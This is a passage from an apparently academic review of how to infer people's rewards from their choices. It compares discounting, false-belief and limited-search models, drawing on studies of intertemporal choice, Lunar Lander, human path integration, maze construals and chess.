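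They compared exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with three heuristic models. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential discounting with one extra reduction for anything that isn't immediate. The heuristic models have no discount curve applied to a reward's value. The most successful of them, the intertemporal choice heuristic (ITCH), adds up four comparisons:

P(later) = L(w_0 + w_1(x_2 − x_1) + w_2(x_2 − x_1)/x* + w_3(t_2 − t_1) + w_4(t_2 − t_1)/t*)

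Here x_1 and x_2 are the two amounts, t_1 and t_2 are the two delays, x* and t* are their averages, and L(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the total into a probability.

ITCH can produce the greater patience about distant rewards that hyperbolic discounting was meant to explain. With weights of 0.1 on the money terms, −0.1 on the time terms and w_0 = 0, the model gives a 68% chance of choosing $20 tomorrow over $10 today. If both payments move ten days later, the chance rises to 72%, because one day is now a smaller fraction of the wait. An observer who sees this pattern therefore can't conclude that people discount hyperbolically.

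The main score was the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the predicted probability of the later option and the person's choice, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a fair coin scores 0.5. With the wordings pooled, ITCH scored 0.400 and the other two heuristics scored 0.408 and 0.458. A biased coin, based only on how often people chose the later option, scored 0.467. All three discounting models scored 0.492, barely better than a fair coin.

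The main reason was the discounting models' noise rule, the Boltzmann formula, in which the difference in value between two options determines the probability of each. No single β suits differences of both $5 and $50,000. If β is 0.0001, a difference of $50,000 gives the better option a probability of 0.993, while a difference of $5 gives it 0.5001. In a supplement, Ericson and colleagues made the noise depend on the ratio of the values instead, so that 5 against 10 is as hard a choice as 50,000 against 100,000. The scores improved to 0.417 for exponential, 0.413 for hyperbolic and 0.411 for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Changing the noise rule affected the scores more than ten times as much as changing the discount curve. ITCH's lead shrank from 0.092 to 0.011.

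Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalyzed these choices. They fitted the models to each person separately as well as to everyone together, and they added NLL as a score:

| Model | MAD, one fit for everyone | MAD, fit to each person | NLL, fit to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | .467 | .371 | .576 |
| ITCH | .399 | .220 | 1.306 |
| Exponential, difference noise | .493 | .313 | .718 |
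| Exponential, ratio noise | .416 | .261 | .501 |
| Hyperbolic, difference noise | .493 | .333 | .728 |
| Hyperbolic, ratio noise | .413 | .286 | .537 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, difference noise | .493 | .324 | .876 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, ratio noise | .411 | .250 | .601 |

ITCH has the best MAD in the table and the worst NLL, which is possible because overconfident predictions can improve MAD. Suppose someone chooses the later option 60% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.6 has an average MAD of 0.48, while one that predicts 0.99 has a better MAD of 0.40. The correct model has the better NLL, 0.67 compared with 1.85. ITCH's NLL of 1.306 is much worse than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 0.5, so it was often confident and wrong. It probably overfitted, because it has five weights to estimate from fewer than 25 choices. Removing w_0 improved its NLL to 1.018, which is still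 worse than chance.

Ericson and colleagues report that log-likelihood gave similar results to MAD, but they fitted one set of parameters to many people, which makes overfitting less likely. Fitting each person separately is closer to what reward inference needs, and when the models were fitted that way, every discounting model with ratio noise had a better NLL than the heuristics.

The reanalysis doesn't favor time inconsistency, however. The exponential model had the best NLL, and even a hyperbolic model with a second parameter scored 0.515. Wulff and van den Bos suggest that this may be because six weeks is too short a delay for the curves to separate. The questions also paired sums of up to $101,000 with short waits, which makes many of them easy. The analysis doesn't rule out heuristics, since one was the best model for a substantial minority of people.

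### Newer comparisons

Later studies haven't settled which curve is best. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* describes the field as having no consensus on the form of discounting. The study cross-validated exponential and hyperbolic models, each with both kinds of noise, by leaving out one choice at a time.

*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* found that most discounting models failed to capture the magnitude effect, the tendency of people to wait more readily for large sums than for small ones. If value is proportional to money, doubling both sums doubles both discounted values, so it can't change which option a discounter prefers. ITCH and two other heuristics also described the data less well than the best models, by a criterion that estimates out-of-sample fit without holding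 out data. An analyst who ignored the magnitude effect could mistake the effect of higher stakes for greater patience.

Held-out prediction can also favor the wrong curve if one model is flexible enough to match another's predictions. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compared three discount curves: exponential, hyperbolic and constant sensitivity. The hyperbolic and constant-sensitivity curves have the same number of parameters, but constant sensitivity can also describe people who become more impatient as rewards get further away. In simulations where the true curve was hyperbolic, cross-validation selected constant sensitivity too often.

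Cueva therefore scores each model by its description length, which adds a penalty for flexibility:

−ln p(data | best fit) + ln Σ p(data′ | best fit to data′)

The sum covers every dataset the experiment could have produced, so a model that could fit almost anything gets a large penalty. In data from a 2010 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, people were less impatient about more distant rewards. The constant-sensitivity model did best under cross-validation, by a small margin, and the hyperbolic model did best under description length. Exponential discounting was not the best model by either measure, though it had the best result in Wulff and van den Bos's reanalysis.

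Response times can improve predictions whichever discount curve is right. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) used 100 people's choices between sooner and later payments, with about 40 held-out choices per person. Its main model assumes that evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and that it builds up faster when the preference is stronger. Trained on choices alone, the model got 7.5% of held-out choices wrong. Adding response times to the training data lowered this to 6.3%. A competing model got 12.2% wrong. A quick decision suggests a strong preference, so response times contain information about the reward that choices alone do not.

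*A large-scale dataset of choice and response-time data in intertemporal choice* (2026) now makes larger comparisons possible. It combines data from 100 studies, covering 11,852 people and 1,172,644 choices. Each person made about 99 choices on average, four times as many as in the data that Wulff and van den Bos reanalyzed.

More data on choices about money may still not show how people plan around donuts or exercise. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016), written by the four researchers behind the ITCH study, distinguishes choices about payments from choices about consumption or effort. Payment choices directly measure the rate of return that people require, but converting this rate into a discount curve takes further assumptions. Someone who receives $100 today can save it, and someone who expects $110 later can borrow against it, so people need not enjoy the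 money on the day it is paid.

### Which rewards behavior can reveal

Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst could not determine how a person would act under a different discount curve, even if the analyst knew the person's actual discount curve, noise level and type of planner and could watch them forever.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person therefore buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" person,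 who keeps to the original plan and exercises.

A second naive person might get 1 from owning a membership, lose 1 by exercising and get no later benefit from it. At the start, joining is again worth 1 more than going home, and after joining, exercising is again worth 1 less than going home. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives both people the same probabilities at every step, whatever β is. But without discounting, the first person would do best to exercise, for a total of 13, while the second would do best to join and go home. However long we watched them at this gym, we couldn't tell which of them would benefit from a push to exercise.

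Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of a naive or sophisticated planner with Boltzmann noise determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. As in the example, the values of all actions in a state can shift by the same amount without changing behavior. The corresponding change in reward has no simple formula, but in tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, an analyst can always compute it by working backward from the last step.

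They also prove that for any reward, there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different optimal policy under a given exponential discount factor. This holds in nearly every task of this kind if the person discounts the first step differently from an exponential discounter with that factor. If the two discount the first step equally but later steps differently, as with k = 1 and γ = 0.5, they prove only that it holds in some tasks.

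Any of the equivalent rewards will do for predicting the same person in the same task, but they can imply different choices for that person without present bias. Exponential discounting has the same problem, since the behavior of a discounter with γ = 0.5 doesn't determine the best policy for γ = 0.9.

The proofs concern behavior in a single task. Changing the task can help distinguish people who behave alike in it, as varying the delay did for the three discounters at the start. If the benefit of exercise were immediate, the first gym member would gain 14 by exercising and the second would still lose 1, so their behavior would differ.

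## False beliefs: people who plan well for a world they misunderstand

In false-belief models, a person plans well and keeps to the plan but is wrong about the world. A hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, can know exactly where each action leads and still abandon a plan. False beliefs lead to systematic errors, so an observer can easily mistake these errors for preferences.

### Three ways to be wrong

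Suppose a driver who only wants to arrive early can take a short road, which takes 10 minutes today, or a long road, which takes 14. The driver takes the long one. The driver could have a false belief about the current state, such as thinking there is a 30% chance of roadworks that would add 20 minutes to the short road, and so expect it to take 16 minutes on average. The driver could also have a false belief about what actions do, knowing that the short road is icy but overestimating how much ice slows a car, and so expect it to take 20 minutes. Or the driver may forget something that matters, such as a level crossing that accounts for 5 of the long road's 14 minutes, and expect the long road to take only 9.

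In each case, an observer who assumes the driver's beliefs are true has to give the long road a bonus worth more than 4 minutes, as if the driver liked the view. Predictions based on that bonus fail once the belief changes. The driver would switch to the short road after hearing that it is clear, learning how the car handles on ice or remembering the crossing, while someone who liked the view would stay on the long road.

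The three mistakes enter the planner's equations in different places. A person who is unsure of the current state plans from a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s):

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(b′ | b, a) max Q(b′, a′)

The first sum runs over states and the second over the beliefs that the person might hold next. After taking action a and observing o, an ideal reasoner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

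b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here O(o | s′) is the chance of observing o in state s′. A person can end up with false beliefs by starting from an inaccurate initial belief b or by misjudging O, for example by trusting an outdated map. The distorted odds in the maze-search models were false beliefs about the state.

When a person has a false belief about what actions do, their internal dynamics model P̂ replaces the true dynamics P in the usual formula for Q. The person chooses actions using P̂, but P determines what happens next. Someone who leaves objects out of the plan also uses the wrong transition probabilities, but does so by simplifying a model of the world that may otherwise be accurate.

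### Learning what people think the controls do

A recording of a game shows what each action did, but not what the player expected it to do. Reddy and colleagues therefore work backward from the choice of action. They give players several tasks with known rewards R_i and assume that the soft Bellman equation, the step-by-step form of the maximum-entropy model, holds under the player's own beliefs:

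Q_i(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

As before, V_i is the soft maximum of Q_i. Each task has its own Q_i because the goals differ, but all tasks share one P̂. The method searches for the Q_i and P̂ that minimize

−Σ ln π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

where δ_i is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation and ρ is a fixed weight. The first term favors values that make the player's actions likely. The second penalizes values that no plan under P̂ would produce, and it is what connects the player's actions to P̂.

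With only one training task, the method can explain any action by assuming the player expected it to lead straight to the goal. If the player also has training tasks with goals in other places, the same belief about each button has to fit what the player presses in every task, which rules out most such explanations.

Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that keeps P̂ close to the real dynamics:

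P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a)

Here f is the probability that a player who takes action a expects the effect of action a_int. Under this prior, players can mix up which button has which effect, but they can't believe that a button has an effect that no button has.

In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid with 49 possible targets, the researchers scrambled the buttons, so a user might press "left" believing it meant "down". Estimates of users' beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place. Another simulated user steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered that belief.

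### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a craft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as training tasks. Each person played 45 episodes without help and 45 with it. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings as candidates for what players believed about the physics.

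Game speed had by far the largest effect on the fit, and a speed slower than the real one explained players' actions better. This is consistent with their frequent crashes, which looked as if they underestimated gravity. However, the study reports no likelihood for held-out actions, so it doesn't show that slower physics predicts new play better.

The assistance program used the fitted beliefs to work out where the player was trying to go. Whenever the player pressed a button, it found the result the player would expect under P̂, then took the action whose real result was closest. Players succeeded more often and crashed less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both), but the paper plots the rates without listing them. Actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

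The assistance gives some evidence that the fitted model works for new people. The program helped each new participant by using a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. Refitting the model afterward to that participant's own play did not change it.

The study is weaker evidence that players had false beliefs. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help that person too. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real ones are too demanding. The study doesn't compare these explanations.

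The test of reward learning used simulated users with scrambled buttons, not the 12 players. If such a user presses "left" to go down, an observer who assumes the user knows the buttons infers that something good lies to the left. Standard IRL failed to learn accurate rewards from these users, but succeeded when it used the beliefs estimated by Reddy and colleagues' method. Learning rewards and beliefs together from the start did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The simulated users planned exactly as the method assumes, so the test is close to a best case.

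### Beliefs about one's own movement

When the reward is also unknown, an analyst can use *inverse rational control* to try to estimate it together with the beliefs, provided that a few parameters describe both. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied this method to foraging. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended it to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020). They describe an animal that acts optimally under a flawed model of the world as "rational but not optimal".

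Kwon and colleagues first train neural networks to act well in a family of tasks. The networks take the physics, the reliability of the senses and the rewards as inputs, so they don't need retraining for each candidate set of beliefs. The simulated animal continually estimates its position and how uncertain that estimate is.

The experimenter can see where the animal went but not what it sensed along the way. The method therefore samples many sequences of observations the animal could have had, finds the parameters that make the recorded behavior most likely on average, and repeats both steps. Kwon and colleagues tested this only on simulated agents, which had to steer to the remembered location of a "firefly" that had appeared briefly. They knew the agents' true parameters, and the method recovered them.

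Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, gave a similar task to 15 people, who completed about 1,450 trials each. A target appeared for one second in virtual reality, and the participant then steered to its location with a joystick but was never told how close they had come. The joystick's response varied from trial to trial. With a time constant τ of 0.6 seconds, the joystick mostly set the participant's speed. With a τ of 3 seconds, it was sluggish and mainly set the acceleration. Participants sensed their movement by seeing the ground pass, by feeling a platform move in darkness, or by both seeing and feeling the motion.

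For the same target, participants traveled further when the joystick was more sluggish. An observer who assumed that they understood the joystick would have to conclude that they preferred to stop further away on those trials. Stavropoulos and colleagues instead assume that participants always aimed for the same place but misjudged τ, because they combined what they sensed with a prior expectation:

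ln τ̂ = (λ² ln τ + μ) / (λ² + 1)

Here τ̂ is the participant's estimate, μ is the expected value of ln τ, and λ is the width of the prior divided by the width of the sensory evidence. A small λ means that the participant mostly relies on the prior. The weight on the true value is λ²/(λ² + 1), which gives the last column when applied to the average λ:

| What participants sensed | Correlation between τ and error in distance | Average λ | Weight on the true value |
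|---|---|---|---|
| Platform motion only | 0.52 | 0.30 | 8% |
| Vision only | 0.36 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Both | 0.37 | 0.80 | 39% |

Suppose a person expects a τ of 1.8 seconds, near the middle of the values in the experiment, but the true value is 3 seconds. The person estimates 1.9 seconds with a weight of 8%, and 2.3 seconds with a weight of 51%.

To compare models, the researchers fed each participant's recorded joystick movements through the estimated dynamics to calculate where the participant thought they had stopped. If the model is right, errors in this believed position should not correlate with τ. The correlation fell to about zero under the model above, and a version in which the prior changed after every trial did equally well. A model in which people assumed the same τ on every trial worked about as well for platform motion, but failed when people could see. A model in which people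 used the previous trial's τ did not fully remove the correlation either. A model in which people never estimated τ, and switched from accelerating to braking at a set distance from the target, predicted a much stronger effect of the joystick than people showed.

This comparison measures how well each model accounts for a pattern in the data, not how well it predicts held-out movements. The researchers also chose the parameters to make the believed errors small, which favors a low correlation. The simpler models' failure is therefore more informative than the best model's success.

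*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) found a similar mismatch in rhesus monkeys using a brain-machine interface. Differences between the monkeys' internal models and the real interface explained about 65% of their movement errors. The evidence for these internal models came from neural activity as well as behavior.

### Leaving things out of the plan

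People may also choose to plan with a simplified picture, even when the full one is in front of them. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call such a picture a "construal". It contains a subset c of the causes and effects in the task, and the transition probabilities come from multiplying them together:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π φ_i(s′ | s, a)

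In their mazes, φ_i represents obstacle i blocking movement. If the person leaves out that obstacle, the plan treats the space as free. The value of a construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step and each obstacle costs 1. The person chooses construals with probability proportional to exp(VOR(c)/0.1).

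An obstacle across the planned route is worth including in a mental map, because a person who left it out would keep walking into it. An obstacle off to the side is usually not worth including. However, some obstacles far from the best route also matter, because they block what would otherwise look like a shortcut. The model predicts that people will include these "critical" obstacles, while the simpler idea that people notice whatever is close to their path does not.

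In the first experiment, 161 people moved through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. When the model's predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, rated awareness was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 78 people planned routes through mazes with critical obstacles and were then asked which of two obstacles had been there. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

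Ho and colleagues also tested people who saw the same mazes without planning a route, or who followed a trail of breadcrumbs through them. Accounting for what these people remembered reduced the model's coefficient from 0.65 to 0.58 for accuracy and from 0.10 to 0.04 for confidence. Memory for the obstacles therefore seems to depend on planning, while confidence seems to depend more on looking at the maze and moving through it.

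The researchers compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and how often a search algorithm would run into each obstacle. They removed one predictor at a time and measured the loss of fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. For all nine measures, removing the construal model caused the largest or second-largest loss. The model's parameters were fixed for this comparison, so its advantage did not come from fitting them to the responses. But the study tests predictions of awareness, memory and which obstacles people inspect. It doesn't test whether construals predict people's next moves better than a Boltzmann model does.

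The model also doesn't explain how people find a good construal. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues made a plan for every one and tested each plan in the real maze. That is much more work than planning once with all seven obstacles, so people must have an easier way of deciding what to ignore, and it may lead them to ignore the wrong things.

### A driver who ignores ice

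Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add such errors to the model and try to infer them from behavior. The probability of a construal c is now proportional to exp(VOR(c) + H(c)), where H adds a fixed positive or negative weight for each object of a given kind. For example, a weight of −10 on ice makes the driver much less likely to take ice into account.

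They used a grid in which a car earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 on ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that assumed full attention. The model started from the true reward, and they could adjust a bonus for driving on ice, an extra bonus for ice between cones, β, the rate of random actions and the discount factor.

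Even with all of these adjustments, the driver crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted IRL model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The model's driving was also noisier, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver believed both patches were ordinary road. The model included the slipping, so it needed a reward bonus for ice to explain why the driver crossed it, and the same bonus did not fit the driver's behavior on both patches.

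This result depends on the limited choice of rewards. A separate reward for every action in every state, like the logarithm-of-frequency reward, could match how often the driver takes each action in each state. But the driver decides what to ignore once, at the start of the trip, so a driver who ignores ice early on is more likely to ignore it later. A model with independent errors can't capture this correlation, even with these rewards.

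Banerjee and colleagues also simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips each. They recovered the weights on ice and cones well, but not the weight on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers take parked cars into account almost regardless of their bias, and their behavior therefore reveals little about it.

A larger test used ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but a trained AI policy drove the car whose biases the researchers were estimating. They simulated 215 drivers, each paying attention to one other vehicle per trip, and recovered each driver's biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving. The reward was known throughout. The only human data in the study came from the recorded traffic, and Banerjee and colleagues name tests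 on human behavior as an important next step.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Suppose a person is indifferent between a certain reward of 4 and an action that yields a reward of R 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. An observer who assumes the person knows the odds infers that R = 5. If the person thinks the chance is only 40%, R = 10. More choices of the same kind can't distinguish these two values, because the choices depend only on the product of R and the believed probability. A choice between R for certain and 6 for certain would distinguish them. With β = 1, the person takes R 27% of the time if it is worth 5 and 98% of the time if it is worth 10.

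The number of unknowns grows quickly in longer tasks. In the earlier example with 100 states and five actions, unrestricted beliefs about transitions add 49,500 unknowns to the reward's 500. Rawat and Rust review the information and assumptions that can narrow these down.

Knowing the reward helps most directly, as in the Lunar Lander study and the tennis example. The economists who studied tennis serves also had to restrict the form of the players' beliefs. They attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs about how each serve would affect the game.

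Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from observed transitions. This makes the reward easier to identify, but it rules out false beliefs from the start. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics, implicitly make the same assumption.

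Another approach is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, like the reference action in the proof about present bias. For example, in a study of people reading serialized fiction, the researchers assumed that quitting had a reward of zero. The anchor determines the other rewards only if the analyst already knows the reader's beliefs and discount factor. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly but give the wrong rewards.

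Observing the same person in different environments can also help identify the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. When the person has false beliefs, the benefit depends on whether they notice the difference. If a joystick becomes more sluggish and the person keeps steering as before, the second environment reveals little about the reward, though it does suggest that the person's beliefs haven't changed. In Stavropoulos and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied on platform motion came close to steering as before.

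Rawat and Rust add that some predictions don't require identifying a unique reward, because every reward consistent with the behavior gives the same prediction. They also note that there is little work on telling whether people choose badly because they can't optimize or because their beliefs are wrong.

Information other than choices can narrow this down. In one version of Ho and colleagues' mazes, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. If someone walks into an obstacle they never uncovered, the observer knows that their original plan didn't include the obstacle and doesn't need a preference or a random error to explain the collision.

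## Limited computation: search budgets in chess, board games, language games and link navigation

People can understand a task perfectly and still plan badly because they stop thinking before they find the best plan. Limited-computation models explain planning errors this way.

### Errors where the good option is hard to find

Under the softmax over optimal values, the chance of a mistake depends only on what the options are worth. A person with limited search also makes more mistakes when the good option is hard to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. The person normally prefers the orange star, but goes to the blue one when the path to the orange star is harder to find, even if that path isn't any longer.

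Suppose the person goes to the orange star 90% of the time in an open maze and 30% of the time in a maze full of dead ends, where the best path is just as long. The stars' values are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann model must predict the same percentage for both. Fitted to equal numbers of trips in each, it predicts 60% and, with β = 1, implies that the orange star is worth 0.41 more than the blue one. Fitted to the open maze alone, it implies a difference of 2.20, while fitted to the maze with dead ends alone, it implies that the blue star is worth 0.85 more than the orange one.

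A search model can explain the choices in both mazes with a single preference for the orange star. In this model, the person finds the path through the dead ends a third of the time. When they find it, they choose the orange star 90% of the time; otherwise, they take the blue star. The model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.47 per choice, compared with 0.67 for the Boltzmann model.

Computers have worked out the correct result of chess positions with up to six pieces, so endgames can be used to test models on real behavior. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) analyzed about 227 million endgame moves by nearly 250,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. If players care only about the result, all winning moves in a position have the same value, and the Boltzmann model gives them equal probabilities. But players chose a winning move less often when it was further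 from checkmate or left the opponent more possible replies. They chose a losing move more often when it had these features. In an online experiment with nearly 4,000 players, the same two features made it harder to judge whether a move won, drew or lost.

One possible repair keeps the assumption that players choose the move that seems best, but makes their estimates noisier for complicated moves. Suppose a position has three winning moves and a player's estimates of them are equally noisy, so each move looks best a third of the time. If one estimate becomes far noisier than the others, that move will look best about half the time, and each of the other two about a quarter of the time. Making one winning move more complicated should therefore make players choose the other winning moves less often.

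Salant and Spenkuch found that players chose winning moves more often when those moves were easier to evaluate. This fits a form of satisficing in which a player considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough, because a winning move that is hard to evaluate is more likely to seem inadequate. Among players with at least 1,000 recorded choices, the researchers rejected the model in which players choose the best move for more than 80%. Some players may prefer quick wins, especially when short of time, but the rejection also held in games with long time limits and when the researchers measured complexity by the number of replies. They tested the direction of these effects and did not score the models on held-out moves.

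### Summing over hidden budgets

Jacob and colleagues' model treats the amount of search as a hidden quantity. Each person or group i has its own distribution over budgets b, described by parameters η_i, and everyone shares the reward parameters θ:

π(a | s) = Σ p(b | η_i) π(a | s; θ, b)

The sum includes all budgets up to a maximum. In the example with the stars, the budgets too small to find the path through the dead ends would have a total probability of two thirds.

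The model uses *anytime algorithms*, which build each result on the previous one and can return an answer whenever they stop, because running a separate search for every budget would be slow. A search to depth 20 also produces the answers for depths 1 to 19, so the sum over budgets takes about as long to compute as its last term. The method then fits θ and η to make the observed actions most likely.

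The model draws a new budget for every action, so it treats errors as independent, as the Boltzmann model does. But its errors are less arbitrary, because a given budget tends to lead to the same mistakes in the same position.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on one simulated task and two human ones. These are the top-1 accuracies:

| Test | Behavior | Rival model | Rival | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
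| Maze | Simulated | Boltzmann | 20% | 44% |
| Color game, grouped by skill | Human | Boltzmann | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Color game, grouped by difficulty | Human | Boltzmann | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Human | Fitted exploration constant | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | Human | Fitted exploration constant | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | Human | Fitted exploration constant | 43.61% | 44.15% |

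### Simulated mazes

The budget model has a large lead only in the maze, where the researchers generated the data from the budget model itself. The maze had five exits with unknown rewards. Five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, estimated the value of the best position they could reach, and chose their next step with a softmax.

The model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's fitted β was about the same for all five agents. This shows that behavior can reveal a search budget under ideal conditions and that β is a poor substitute for one. The accuracies are less informative, because the Boltzmann model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four directions. A model with a fixed depth of 20 scored 16%.

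Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the exits. Some of the errors must also come from the agents' random choices. The paper doesn't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the maze results don't show whether a model with the right budget also infers the right reward.

### Describing colors

The first human test used a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colors. The speaker describes one of them, and both win if the listener picks it. The data come from 46,994 rounds across 948 games, and the researchers held out a tenth for testing.

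Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. Suppose the target is a bluish purple and one of the other colors is a plainer purple. A listener who takes words literally picks the target 50% of the time after hearing "purple" and 80% of the time after hearing "blue". A speaker who reasons about this listener chooses between the two words in proportion to those percentages, so they say "blue" 62% of the time. A listener can then reason about that speaker, and so on. The rival Boltzmann model fixes the reasoning at one round and fits an inverse temperature instead.

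The two models predicted the speaker's target about equally well. Across about 4,700 test rounds, the budget model predicted about five more correctly than the other model when players were grouped by skill (0.1 percentage points) and about 38 fewer when rounds were grouped by difficulty (0.8 points). A literal listener with no further reasoning scored 83.3%, so the task leaves little room for either model to improve. In predicting the listener's choice, the budget model again did better with players grouped by skill (83.1% against 82.3%) and worse with rounds grouped by difficulty (82.1% against 82.7%).

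The inferred budgets make sense. The model described the least successful players as purely literal speakers and the more successful ones as a mixture, and it inferred reasoning about the listener only in the hardest rounds. The fitted inverse temperatures showed no such clear pattern. So the two models explain people's word choices differently, even though their held-out accuracy is nearly the same.

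### Chess moves

For chess, Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves from Lichess. For any position, the network predicts the next human move and estimates who will win. The budget model then uses these predictions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising continuations. At each point, it explores the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c π_0(a | s) √N / (n_a + 1)

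Here Q is the move's estimated value so far, π_0 is the network's prediction of human play, N is the number of visits to all moves in this position, and n_a is the number of visits to this move. The exploration constant c sets how strongly the search favors moves that people usually play. The budget is the number of positions the search evaluates.

The rival model fixes the budget and fits c, so the chess test doesn't compare limited search with Boltzmann noise. The test also doesn't involve learning a reward, because the researchers trained the value estimates beforehand and fitted only the budgets or c. A larger budget and a smaller c both give the search more influence relative to the imitated move, which may be why the two models predict almost equally well.

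The network alone predicted 42.06% of moves, and adding a search with a fixed budget of 100 raised this to 43.64%. Fitting the budget added another 0.5 points. The budget model correctly predicted between 40 and 65 more of the 12,040 test moves than the fitted constant did. Its leads under the three groupings come from the same moves, so they are not independent confirmations. There still seems to be no direct comparison between hidden budgets and a fitted Boltzmann model on human chess moves.

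The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time limit, across games lasting from under half a minute to 25 minutes or more. A model of search should infer larger budgets when players have more time to think. The effect of the opponent's rating suggests that people search more when they need to, much as Eluchans and colleagues found in their puzzles.

The link with the player's own rating is harder to interpret. A single network imitates players of every level, so a strong player whose first instinct is better than average could look like someone who searches more. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe this as the long-standing question of whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead.

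### Searching in four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, addressed that question by fitting pattern recognition and search separately. Their game resembles tic-tac-toe, but players need four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. It is complex enough to reward planning and simple enough to model one player at a time.

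The model values a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line with room to complete it:

V(s) = Σ w_i (own_i − opponent_i)

The weight w_i sets how much pattern i matters, and another term rewards pieces near the center. To choose a move, the model goes through four steps:

1. Drop some of the patterns at random, as if the player had overlooked them.
2. Score the position after each possible move, with some random noise, and discard any move that scores far below the best.
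3. Follow the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, score the possible continuations at its end, and use them to update the values of the earlier moves.
4. After each such update, stop with a fixed probability and play the best move found, or else repeat step 3.

The model also has a small chance of making a random move. It has ten parameters, which the researchers fitted to each person separately.

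In games between 40 people, who made about 137 moves each, the model predicted 40.8% of held-out moves under fivefold cross-validation. On an empty board, a random guess would be right 1 time in 36. An earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning*, explains what happened to the held-out likelihood when they removed or replaced parts of the model:

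| Change to the model | Effect on held-out fit |
|---|---|
| Remove any one pattern | Considerably worse |
| Remove the search | Considerably worse |
| Never overlook patterns | Considerably worse |
| Use the objectively best weights | Poor |
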